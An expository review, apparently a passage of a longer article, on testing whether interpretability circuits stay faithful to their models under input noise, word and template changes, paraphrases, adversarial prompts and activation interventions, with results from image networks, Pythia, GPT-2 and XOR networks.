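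This happens because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, for example when the component needs another one to cancel it. Hadad and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the circuit must agree with the model on every input in the region, even when the activations outside the circuit are set to any values they can reach on inputs from a region at least as large. The proof assumes that values different components take on different inputs can occur together. Under these conditions, a single pass ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

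### How often circuits found on clean images fail

Hadad and colleagues tested four small image networks. In the MNIST network, which is fully connected with 24 hidden units and ten outputs, the components are single neurons. In the other three, they are convolutional filters: 72 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), 48 for the traffic signs of GTSRB, and 8 for TaxiNet, which predicts a control value for an aircraft from a picture of the runway. For each network, they took at least 100 batches of three test images, usually of one class, and searched for two circuits per batch. One search used the verifier. The other, which they call sampling-based, only checked that the gap was within δ on the three images. Both searches set everything outside the circuit to zero.

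| Network | Radius r | Tolerance δ | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Mean size, sampled | Mean size, certified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 | 180 |

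All of the certified circuits are input-robust because the search required it. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how little larger the certified ones are. On MNIST, the certified circuits at this radius contain about four neurons that the sampled ones lack, and lack about one that the sampled ones contain. A search that uses only clean images therefore finds most of the same circuit but misses a few parts that matter for nearby inputs, like the omitted path in the XOR example.

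The percentages are of circuits, not inputs. A circuit counts as robust only if the verifier proves that the gap stays within δ throughout the boxes around all three images. A single input in the boxes where the gap exceeds δ makes the circuit fail, so 19.2% is compatible with nearly perfect agreement on random noise. Hadad and colleagues left out the 1% to 5% of circuits for which the check timed out.

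For example, suppose that near a 784-pixel image the gap is linear, with the same slope for every pixel, and equals 1 at the image itself. Suppose also that moving every pixel by r in the worst direction adds 1.1 to the gap. The largest gap is then 2.1, so the circuit fails with a tolerance of δ = 2. But at a random point in the box, the changes from different pixels mostly cancel, and the gap averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.023. The tolerance is 44 standard deviations above that average, so drawing random points would almost certainly never reveal a violation.

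The baseline in the table used no noise, since its "samples" were the three clean images. The comparison therefore shows that agreement on clean inputs is weak evidence of agreement on nearby inputs, but it doesn't show how many of the failing circuits a noise test would have caught. For judging noise tests, that is the most important number missing from the experiment. Anyone with the circuits could get it with little compute by running each one on a few thousand noisy copies of its three images.

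For the three classification networks, the guarantee also covers only the logit of the correct class. Two networks can agree on this logit to within 2 and still choose different classes, because the guarantee doesn't limit the other logits. Hadad and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with other criteria. Only 6% of the sampled circuits were robust when all ten logits had to stay within 4 of the model's, but 73% were robust when the correct class had to keep roughly half of its original lead over the runner-up. So the failure rate depends on the measure of agreement as much as the ranking of circuits does.

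A parallel experiment tested ablation. It kept the input fixed and varied the activations outside the circuit over all the values they take when the model's input moves within a box. Depending on the network, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with those activations set to zero kept the gap within the tolerance, compared with 33% to 63% of those found with averages instead. The verified search again reached 100% with circuits of similar size. The verifier timed out more often here, in 31% of the checks for CIFAR-10.

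### Do infinitesimal perturbations break these circuits?

In their list of contributions, Hadad and colleagues write that "even infinitesimal perturbations break the faithfulness of sampling-based circuits". Taken literally, this can't be right. A ReLU network is continuous, so a small enough change to the input changes the gap only slightly. If the gap at an image is e, which is less than δ, the Lipschitz bound guarantees that it stays within δ up to a radius of at least

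(δ − e)/L,

with L measured for the same kind of distance as the radius. Only a circuit whose gap at a clean image is exactly δ could fail for arbitrarily small changes, and that would be a coincidence.

Their own results are consistent with this. At a fixed tolerance, a larger share of sampled circuits is robust when the boxes have a smaller radius.

| Network | Radius r | Sampled circuits that are input-robust | Mean size of certified circuits |
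|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 0% | 28.8 of 34 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 19.2% | 15.8 of 34 |
| MNIST | 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 of 34 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 2.0% | 7.9 of 8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 9.5% | 6.8 of 8 |
| TaxiNet | 0.001 | 62.2% | 6.1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 19.2 of 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | 73.7% | 18.0 of 72 |

A weaker version of the claim holds up well. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such benchmarks, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, which is too small for anyone to see. More than half of the sampled MNIST circuits fail somewhere within that distance.

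The search helps to explain why the safe radius is so small. It keeps removing components while the gap on the clean images is at most δ, so it tends to use up most of the tolerance. If a circuit ends with e = 1.9 when δ = 2, and L is 20, the bound guarantees agreement only up to a radius of 0.005. A looser tolerance need not produce more robust circuits, because the search can use the extra room to remove more components. Raising δ from 0.5 to 1.2 on TaxiNet lowered the robust share from 32.1% to 6.1%, while raising it from 0.5 to 3 on MNIST increased the share from 15.6% to 34.0%. An experimenter who can't run a verifier could therefore search with a tolerance of 1 and report the circuit with a tolerance of 2. This leaves some room for noise but doesn't guarantee any particular radius.

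The last column shows that guarantees over a larger region require larger circuits. At r = 0.01, a certified TaxiNet circuit keeps practically every filter, so it explains very little about the network even though the guarantee holds.

### How much robustness to demand

Researchers disagree about whether a circuit should have to survive the worst input. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that it should, at least if people want to rely on circuits where safety is at stake, because attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding rare exceptions. They add that the exceptions can be informative. Many of the prompts on which the indirect-object circuit did worst involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. They guess that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such contexts. An average over prompts would have hidden this kind of omission, which should count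 against an explanation.

But the worst case can also look bad for reasons that matter less. Seven of the ten worst pairs for a circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions used the same donor prompt, so the replacement activations caused much of the problem. In the ten worst cases for the Greater-Than circuit, the circuit's most likely answer always matched the model's.

The most developed argument against demanding complete robustness concerns ablations rather than input noise. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into about 10,000 active pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one position in a text. Removing the rest, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. They test this with an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination.

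A strict test can reject explanations that are only lookup tables. Suppose someone invented a separate component for every training example, designed to reproduce the model's output on that example alone. Removing all the other components at once would leave the output unchanged, so this lookup table would pass a lenient test while revealing nothing about how the model works. It fails the strict test, which allows any combination of the other components to stay, because those components interfere with each other.

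Complete strictness would also exclude explanations that seem good. Networks may pack more small computations into a layer than it has neurons, and those not in use still add a little interference to the output. Suppose 400 unused computations each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total is typically around 0.2 or less. If an adversary removes only the ones that subtract, the total becomes about 2, and the output changes although none of these computations was in use. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require their optimiser to choose one combination of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults rather than coincidences in a single input. Even so, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps and 25.3 after 160. They believe that a considerably more robust decomposition is possible, but they have no settled answer to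 how much robustness is enough, and suggest asking which ablations people will actually perform.

This argument applies only partly to inputs. An adversarial change to an image can also exploit accidental cancellations, and one could require a single change to work on many images. But the model responds to every input in the region, so a circuit that fails on one of them misdescribes something the model does. With ablations, nobody may ever run the model with the particular combination of pieces the adversary removes. The case for worst-case tests is therefore stronger for inputs than for ablations.

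The strictness of the test should still depend on what the circuit is for. If someone could choose inputs to exploit a gap between the model and its explanation, the maximum error is the only adequate measure. If the disturbances come from a camera sensor, a high percentile of the error under realistic noise is more relevant, and it would be a mistake to reject a circuit because of an input that occurs once in 10¹⁷² draws.

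### A guarantee about the search

Anani and colleagues use the term "certified circuit" for something else, a search result that survives small edits to the dataset. They delete each example at random with probability p, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component is in the circuit if they can conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that more than a share τ of such searches would include it. They exclude components in the same way and leave out the undecided ones. The decisions then hold for every dataset within

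⌊log(1.5 − τ)/log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions, where the brackets mean rounding down. With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this comes to one edit. They report guarantees of up to 59 edits. At the same τ, that many would require deleting about 99% of the examples each time, so it works only with large datasets.

A stable circuit can still disagree with the model. A search that returned the same circuit for every dataset would be perfectly stable but useless. Anani and colleagues tested their certified circuits on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The full model was right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%, so the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 87% of the images. Each circuit is specific to one class and was tested only on images of that class, so even a circuit that always named its class would have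 scored 100%. Anani and colleagues present the high accuracy as a strength. It may be one if the goal is to isolate what a network has learned about crocodiles, for example, but it counts against the circuits as descriptions of what the model does.

### Limits of scale

The method of Anani and colleagues works with large networks because it only has to run a search many times, and storing intermediate results kept the total computation to about 2.4 times that of one search. Verification takes far more computation. Hadad and colleagues needed about 50 minutes per circuit for a CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters, and each circuit covers only the regions around three images. They expect their method to reach larger models as verifiers improve. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based work on circuits still uses small models because the techniques are hard to scale to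 modern transformers. It adds that these proofs certify how a circuit behaves but don't identify a unique correct circuit, so several of the 85 perfect XOR circuits could each have a valid certificate.

Somani obtained proofs for a model the size of GPT-2, but only after removing its normalisation layers, replacing some of its attention heads with short programs and retraining the parts attached to them. In his words, "we must build the object we can verify". The resulting circuit has three connections and chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. It provably makes the right choice on 1,280 fixed prompts, even when every coordinate of the last internal activation moves by up to 0.01. Because the step from there to the logits is linear, the formula for the worst input in a box is exact. All the checks together took 67 seconds. The proof does not cover other prompts or noise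 at the input. Even with these changes to the model, the only exact circuit he found for the closely related task of choosing the right closing bracket kept all 144 of the model's attention heads.

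## Adapting the test to language models

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A slightly shifted copy of the corner (1, 0) is still an input to the XOR network, but a prompt such as "Lisa and Sara went to the garden" cannot be changed by a similarly small amount, because one can only replace a word such as "Sara" with another or leave it alone. Researchers have instead added noise to the vectors that represent the tokens, changed the words, the template or the phrasing, looked for prompts on which the circuit fails, and altered activations inside the network.

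Many of these studies also search for the circuit again after changing the inputs, so they measure the robustness of the search rather than the robustness of one fixed circuit. One can be high while the other is low, because a search may return very different circuits that all match the model equally well.

### Noise on token embeddings

A transformer first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. An experimenter can add Gaussian noise to the embeddings, give the same noisy vectors to the circuit and the model, and gradually increase σ, as for XOR. This is the closest mathematical equivalent of the original test, and the growth formula applies unchanged.

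However, such noise almost never turns one prompt into another. Suppose an embedding has 768 coordinates, as in the smallest GPT-2, and each varies across the vocabulary with standard deviation s. Two unrelated tokens are then about s√(2 × 768) ≈ 39s apart. The noisy embedding of the first token is closer to the second token than to the first only if the noise moves it more than half that distance toward the second, which has probability Φ(−39s/2σ). Even at σ = s, where the noise is about as long as the embedding itself, this probability is around 10⁻⁸⁵. Related tokens lie closer together, but almost all the noisy inputs are still points that no text can produce. If the circuit and the model disagree on these inputs, the disagreement may concern behaviour that never occurs on real text.

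Using a straight line between two embeddings avoids part of this problem. The experimenter uses (1 − t) times the embedding of "Sara" plus t times that of "Anna", so the input moves from one real prompt to another as t goes from 0 to 1. The points in between are still artificial, but the experimenter can check whether disagreement there persists at a prompt that somebody could type.

Researchers first added noise to embeddings to locate components of a model, rather than to test a finished circuit. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a way to find which parts of a model recall a fact. They added noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored internal activations from the clean run to see which of them brought the answer back. In *Towards Best Practices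 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that using noise can identify different components than replacing the subject with another real word. They recommended replacing the subject because noise can produce internal activations unlike any that the model normally has.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues also used embedding noise to find circuits. They relied mainly on EAP-IG, a search method that estimates how much each connection matters by comparing a clean prompt with a corrupted one. It multiplies the change in the connection's activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the output, averaged over several points between the prompts. This avoids running the model separately for every connection. In one experiment, they made the corrupted prompts by adding noise to the embeddings at nine strengths,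 from 0.01 to 5, and repeated the search on GPT-2 at each strength.

The circuits changed with the strength of the noise. The standard deviation of the overlap between circuits was largest relative to the mean at a strength of about 0.2. This is a good reason to report the strength whenever a search uses noise. But the noise supplied the replacement values for the search, and each strength produced its own circuits, so the experiment does not show whether any one circuit keeps matching the model as the input gets noisier.

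### New words in the same template

Changing the words but not the structure of a prompt produces inputs that the model could receive in practice. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a large experiment of this kind, in which the researchers first found new circuits for each set of words and then held them fixed. In the copying task they used, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. The researchers grouped the words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands in proportion to frequency.

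The researchers drew three datasets for each condition and searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits. The search removed a connection if replacing its activation with one from a corrupted prompt changed the output by less than a threshold. Two circuits for the same band shared 39% to 80% of their combined connections on average, depending on the model. Circuits for different bands shared only 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points less. This difference is statistically reliable but about as large as the ordinary variation between datasets.

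They then ran each circuit on the test prompts of the other conditions. In the table, "rarer" covers the two lower bands and "commoner" covers the two upper ones. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Pythia model | Own condition | Other conditions | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 42 | 39 | 43.1 | 29.3 |
| 160M | 92 | 90 | 91.8 | 86.1 |
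| 410M | 96 | 95 | 96.5 | 91.7 |
| 1B | 93 | 90 | 92.5 | 83.4 |
| 1.4B | 88 | 86 | 92.1 | 71.7 |

Changing the words causes an average loss of at most about three points. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that circuits with different edges need not reflect different mechanisms, and a further test supports this. The researchers added the edges found for only one band to the edges common to all five conditions. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on that band.

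This conclusion depends on the method being able to detect different mechanisms where they exist. To check this, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits found for one rule gave the right answer for the other only 58% of the time when choosing between two answers. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all. However, these models were built to have two separate routes, and the differences inside an ordinary language model may be harder to detect.

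The last column is less reassuring than the averages for anyone testing a finished circuit. The scores count right answers rather than agreement with the model, but the four larger models answer at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every band. The 1.4B model's circuits for more common words must therefore disagree with it on at least a fifth of the prompts with rarer words, although the task is the same. The circuits for more common words are also smaller, with 2.5% of the model's edges in the highest band compared with 3.2% in the lowest. The search probably removed connections that the model needs only for harder words, much as a search on clean corners drops the ReLU path that stays off at those corners.

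Rare words are not always the harder test. The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are". Circuits again transferred well, but in four of the five models, circuits found with more common words did better on rarer words than circuits found with rarer words did on more common ones.

Changing the words in a prompt can also change the ablation. In the copying experiment, each prompt's replacement activations came from a corrupted version of that prompt, with random words from the same band. A circuit may therefore do worse in a new band because of the new inputs or because of the new replacement activations. Replacing activations with the same averages in every band would separate these causes, but averages can damage the circuit too much for the test to be useful. Using averages over corrupted prompts reduced accuracy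 in a circuit's own condition to between 14% and 68%.

Miller and colleagues had already shown in 2024 how much a circuit's score depends on choices such as whether to ablate edges or whole nodes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured a related effect using the core of edges common to all conditions. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the core than when it kept only the core edges. A circuit scored with the extra edges may therefore pass a test that changes the input's words because of connections that are not part of the explanation. *MIB* has since provided standard datasets, metrics and public leaderboards, which make scores easier to compare but do not establish which connections are necessary according to a particular explanation.

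### New templates and harder problems

A new template may lead the model to use a different method. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) proposes grouping examples before searching for circuits, so that a search does not merge several mechanisms into one circuit. Its tests on Llama-3.1-8B run the resulting circuits, unchanged, on variants of a task. In one case, a circuit found mainly on problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but the two-operand circuit worked only for its own variant. In another case, neither circuit worked for the other variant, and in a third, every circuit worked for all variants.

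The one-way result shows why experimenters should test transfer in both directions when comparing circuits. Testing only the three-operand circuit on two-operand problems would have made it look general, while testing only the two-operand circuit on three-operand problems would have suggested that the mechanisms were separate.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object identification prompt. The circuits fell into families by template. The same attention head could keep its general role, such as moving a name to the output, while carrying different signals in different templates. Finding the same components therefore doesn't prove that the computation is the same. This is the reverse of the copying experiment, where circuits with different edges did nearly the same job.

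One can also keep the template and make the problem harder. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers, each with one to eight digits. He treated the 64 combinations of lengths as separate subtasks and ran a new circuit search for each. He initially scored every edge by how much ablating it changes performance, rather than choosing a subset of edges. He then compared subtasks by the rank correlation ρ between their scores.

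At a threshold of ρ = 0.6, the subtasks formed roughly five groups, such as those where the first number is longer and those where the second is longer. Swapping the two numbers does not change their sum, yet it could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Sun argues that a model that had learned that addition is commutative would use the same circuit for both orders and do equally well on them. The changes in accuracy match the groups, which suggests, but does not show, that a change of circuit causes the errors.

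The groups may also exaggerate the differences between subtasks. Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges in this analysis, and rank correlation counts a swap between two unimportant edges as much as an equally large swap between two important ones. If most edges barely affect addition, their order is largely noise, which lowers the correlation even when the important edges are the same. At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks belonged to one group. A more direct test would take the top 200 edges for one subtask, a cut-off Sun uses to compare circuits, and run them alone on the other 63 subtasks. If they still produced the model's answers, including its wrong ones, the differences in ranking would matter much less.

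### Paraphrases

Paraphrases change a prompt's wording but keep its meaning, so they resemble the variation in prompts that a model receives in use. Méloux and colleagues paraphrased prompts for two standard tasks, indirect-object identification and Greater-Than, and searched for the circuits again. They compared this with drawing new prompts from the same generator and with resampling the existing prompts with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap. They used GPT-2 and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Overlap is again the share of two circuits' combined edges that appear in both, and circuit error is the rate of disagreement between a circuit and the model.

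| Change to the data | Mean overlap between circuits | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the existing prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling gave the least stable circuits, even though it adds no new prompts. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits others, so with a large dataset it contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The search therefore has less information, and the scores it averages are noisy. For indirect-object identification in GPT-2, Méloux and colleagues computed the effect of each edge exactly, and its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a fast approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

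The low error for paraphrases is hard to compare with the errors in the other two rows, because those rows also include subject-verb agreement, for which there were no paraphrases. On the instruction-tuned Llama, circuits for that task disagreed with the model on 73% to 76% of inputs, so leaving it out could lower the average considerably.

Many of the circuits were also poor explanations even on the original prompts. For indirect-object identification in the same Llama model, different search settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Of the fourteen edges in one of these circuits and the group's median circuit combined, the two shared only one. These results are a serious warning about the search, but they provide little evidence about how a good circuit would respond to paraphrase. A noise test should start with a circuit that matches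 the model on the original prompts.

Running a fixed circuit on a paraphrase raises a further problem, because the paraphrase may have more tokens or put them in a different order. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that existing search methods treat circuits as independent of position. Such a circuit can run on any sentence, but it keeps each of its edges at every position, including positions where the explanation does not need them. This can make transfer look better than it is, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* lists it among its own limitations. A circuit that specifies positions avoids this, but someone has to match the paraphrase's tokens to the original's. If the circuit then fails, the cause may be an incorrect match.

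A paraphrase can also change the model's answer, and the circuit's answer should then change too. Keeping only the paraphrases that the model answers correctly would remove many of the most useful cases, because circuits reproduce a model's errors much less reliably than its correct answers.

### Prompts chosen to make the circuit fail

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found the indirect-object circuit especially unreliable on prompts with romantic objects. They identified these prompts by ranking a large random sample rather than by searching for progressively worse ones.

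Such a search need not take much compute. A template with six free words and 500 candidates for each has about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ versions, so a million random prompts would cover almost none of them. But testing every single-word change to one prompt takes only about 3,000 prompts. The experimenter can keep the change that increases the KL divergence most, repeat from there, and then start again from several other prompts in case the search gets stuck.

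Text being discrete can even help. A template with only two free names and 500 candidates for each has 249,500 ordered pairs of different names, and an experimenter can run them all. The largest error is then the true maximum for that template and ablation, without the verifier that an image network needs.

A search will find odd prompts if they produce large errors, so its results need careful reading. The replacement activations may also cause the failure, as they did for many of the worst prompts in the 2024 study, so researchers should rerun each prompt the search finds with several other donor prompts. It also helps to test whether a single failure extends to a class of ordinary prompts. If the circuit fails on a sentence about a kiss, researchers can write a few hundred normal sentences with romantic objects, match each with a similar sentence about something else, and compare the two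 error rates.

Later studies have mostly examined classes of prompts rather than single worst cases. Zhang and colleagues separated prompts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong, and Franco and colleagues grouped prompts by their internal circuits. Neither approach rules out a worse prompt in the same class.

### Perturbed activations and replacement models

Activations inside a language model are real numbers, so they can be changed in small steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) studied such steps and gives the clearest example of an explanation that fits the model at one point and then diverges from it. It explains the model with a large set of new features rather than a subset of the model's original units. These features replace the model's MLPs (the parts of a transformer that process each token's activations separately) and are trained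 to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Only a small share of the features is active at once, which makes them easier to interpret.

The best such replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the researchers had kept only those that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. For a closer fit, they built a local replacement model for each prompt they wanted to study. They added the remaining error back at each layer and fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The local replacement has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the corrections would produce it for any set of features, even a bad one.

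Ameisen and colleagues therefore held the local replacement fixed, made corresponding changes to activations in both models, and compared the effects on later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised mean squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent if the effects are equally large but point in somewhat different directions, since the squared error is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, where the directions gradually got worse and the sizes could become badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalisation causes the errors in size, because it cannot adjust when the activations change.

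They compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. The comparison is a good one, but a first-order Taylor approximation also has the right slope at that point, and the corrections guarantee only the right value. In the growth formula, the corrections make the difference d zero at the prompt but don't constrain its gradient. The replacement's percentage error in predicting the effect of a change may therefore not shrink as the change gets smaller.

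Larger sets of features reproduced the MLPs' outputs more accurately on ordinary text, but their predictions of how the model responds to changes were slightly worse in direction and considerably worse in size. An experimenter who chose the replacements with the lowest error on clean data would therefore have picked the ones that respond less faithfully. This is a strong reason for a noise test to measure co-movement as well as the error at the original prompt.

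The replacements still predict many individual effects. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated one feature and measured the change in another, the predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. In a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the problem 36 + 59. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Such checks support specific claims about a circuit, even if the whole replacement soon diverges from the model.

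As with images, random noise may barely change an activation along the few directions that matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that the information distinguishing rare from common words in the 1.4B model occupies about 12 of the 2,048 dimensions at one layer. If random noise is spread evenly over all 2,048, the part that falls in those 12 dimensions has only about 8% of the noise's total length. Moving an activation towards its value on another real prompt is usually more informative than adding random noise.

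In the same study, the researchers replaced the full model's activations at the last token with those from another prompt. In the four larger models, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts used words from the same frequency band. This is good evidence that the model represents the bands in the same way. But the test involved no circuit, so it does not show that any of the 75 circuits would respond to the swap as the model does.

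### A protocol for a language-model circuit

These results suggest the following procedure for a circuit such as the one for indirect-object identification.

1. Fix the claim, the masks, the ablation, the donor prompts and the measure of agreement in advance, as in any noise test, and state the token positions too. Check the circuit against the model on unseen prompts from the original template, and against random circuits of the same size.
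2. Change the words within the template, in sets that run from common to rare or from easy to hard. Use at least 300 prompts in each set, which brings the 3/n bound down to 1%.
3. Move the embeddings gradually from one real prompt to another, then add random noise in a separate sweep. Report the results separately from those for real text.
4. Run the same circuit on new templates and paraphrases. Decide how to match the token positions before looking at any scores, and keep the prompts on which the model's answer changes.
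5. Enumerate the template if it is small enough. Otherwise, search for the prompts with the largest error and run them again with other donors.
6. Repeat the original search at least three times on different samples of prompts, and put every resulting circuit through the same tests.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* carried out much of the first, second and last steps for the copying task, although it scored correct answers in the transfer tests and let the replacement activations change with the words. For the fourth step, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* ran fixed circuits on task variants, while Méloux and colleagues used paraphrases only to find new circuits. None of the studies discussed here tested a finished language-model circuit across a range of embedding noise levels or searched automatically for prompts on which such a circuit fails. These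 tests should take a manageable amount of compute. The 75 searches for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, or about ten per circuit, and testing a finished circuit only requires running it and the model on more prompts.

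## Separating circuits that noise leaves tied

Suppose the last layer of a model adds two units that have the same activation h on every input, so the model's logit is 2h. One candidate circuit keeps only the first unit and another keeps only the second, with the missing unit's activation set to zero. Each circuit's logit is then h, which has the right sign but half the size. Because the two circuits compute the same function, they tie at every noise level and on every measure of agreement with the model, however many noise samples are drawn. A verifier would also prove the same maximum error for both.

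An intervention changes an activation inside the network instead of the input. For an input with h = 1.5, the model's logit is 3 and each circuit's is 1.5. If an experimenter reverses the second unit, setting it to −1.5, the model's logit falls to 0. The first circuit doesn't contain that unit, so its logit stays at 1.5. It wrongly predicts no change and is therefore an incomplete explanation. Reversing the first unit instead shows that the second circuit is also incomplete.

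Both circuits fail in the same way, so these interventions still do not distinguish them, but they suggest another candidate, the circuit that keeps both units. Tied circuits can be parts of the same explanation, so it is worth testing their union before picking one.

The fault appears only when the experimenter changes a unit outside the circuit. Reversing the first unit lowers the model's logit from 3 to 0 and the first circuit's from 1.5 to −1.5, so both fall by 3. An experimenter who changed only units inside each circuit would find that the model's logit and the circuit's always changed by the same amount.

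### Interventions on the two XOR circuits

Circuits #34 and #44 of the LessWrong team's XOR network nearly tied on the noise test, but they may compute different functions, so interventions might separate them. The team tried this in *Poking and editing the circuits*, the third post of the series. They set units inside and outside each circuit to either normal values, close to those the unit takes at the four corners, or extreme values far from them. For a unit inside the circuit, they made the same change in the circuit and the model and compared the effects on the two logits. A unit outside the circuit exists only in the model, and changing it should make little difference if the circuit is a full explanation.

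| Units changed | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the circuit | Normal | #34 follows the model slightly more closely than #44 |
| Inside the circuit | Extreme | Most circuits pass |
| Outside the circuit | Normal | #34 and #44 both pass |
| Outside the circuit | Extreme | Every circuit fails |

The team suspects that extreme values inside the circuit do little to separate the tied circuits because tanh saturates in both the model and the circuit. They add that other activation functions might give a different result.

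That is doubtful for units in the last hidden layer, which feed the logit directly. Suppose such a unit has weight 4, with an activation of 0.9 in the model and 0.8 in the circuit. Setting it to 0 lowers the model's logit by 3.6 and the circuit's by 3.2, which differ by 11%. Setting it to −10 lowers them by 43.6 and 43.2, which differ by less than 1%. A larger change therefore makes the circuit look more accurate, whatever the activation function.

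Simple arithmetic also predicts the failures caused by units outside the circuit. If an omitted unit feeds the logit with any nonzero weight, a large enough activation will flip the model's output but not the circuit's. The size of the activation required is more informative. For example, if the model's logit is 3 and the omitted unit's activation is 0.2, then with a weight of 0.5 the activation would have to fall below −5.8 to flip the output, which is impossible for a tanh unit. With a weight of 4, it only has to fall below −0.55, and a noisy input might well push it there.

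The team averaged the four conditions with equal weights and found #34 ahead. The choice of weights can change the ranking. A circuit that leads by 0.05 inside at normal values but trails by 0.06 outside at extreme values would come second in a plain average, because of activations the network may never produce. The lead of #34 probably doesn't depend on the weights, since the two circuits broke down similarly outside, but the scores for each condition are more useful than their average.

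### Four counterfactual scores

In the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the team tested the circuit inside the full model, rather than in isolation as before. They divided the model into the circuit and the rest, and ran the model on a clean input and on a corrupted one. They then copied one part's activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model gave the clean input's output.

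| Score | Activations copied | From | Into | A good circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Circuit | Clean run | Corrupted run | Brings the clean output back |
| Necessity | Circuit | Corrupted run | Clean run | Makes the clean output disappear |
| Completeness | Rest of the model | Clean run | Corrupted run | Leaves the clean output absent |
| Independence | Rest of the model | Corrupted run | Clean run | Keeps the clean output |

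Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. For completeness and independence, #34 alone had the highest score.

The sufficiency and independence tests both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder and look for the clean output. The necessity and completeness tests both combine a corrupted circuit with a clean remainder. On the same pairs of inputs, two tests that use the same combination can give different scores only if the copied activations stay fixed while the network recomputes the others. The circuit's second-layer units then keep their clean values in the sufficiency test, but in the independence test the network recomputes them using corrupted values from first-layer units outside the circuit. So #34 may have won because the excluded units disturb its second layer less than they disturb its rivals' second layers.

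These scores cannot separate the identical units either. With h = 1.5 on the clean input and −1.5 on the corrupted one, all four tests give a logit of 0 for both circuits. Suppose instead that the units contribute 1.2h and 0.8h. Copying the first unit's clean activation into the corrupted run gives a logit of 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, which restores the clean bit, while copying the second unit's gives −0.6, which does not. The first circuit would score 100% for sufficiency and the second 0%, although both units compute the same thing and both circuits give the right bit on every input. A decisive counterfactual result can therefore reflect only a larger share of the logit. The logit error in an ordinary noise test would also favour the first circuit, at 0.8|h| on each input against 1.2|h| for the second.

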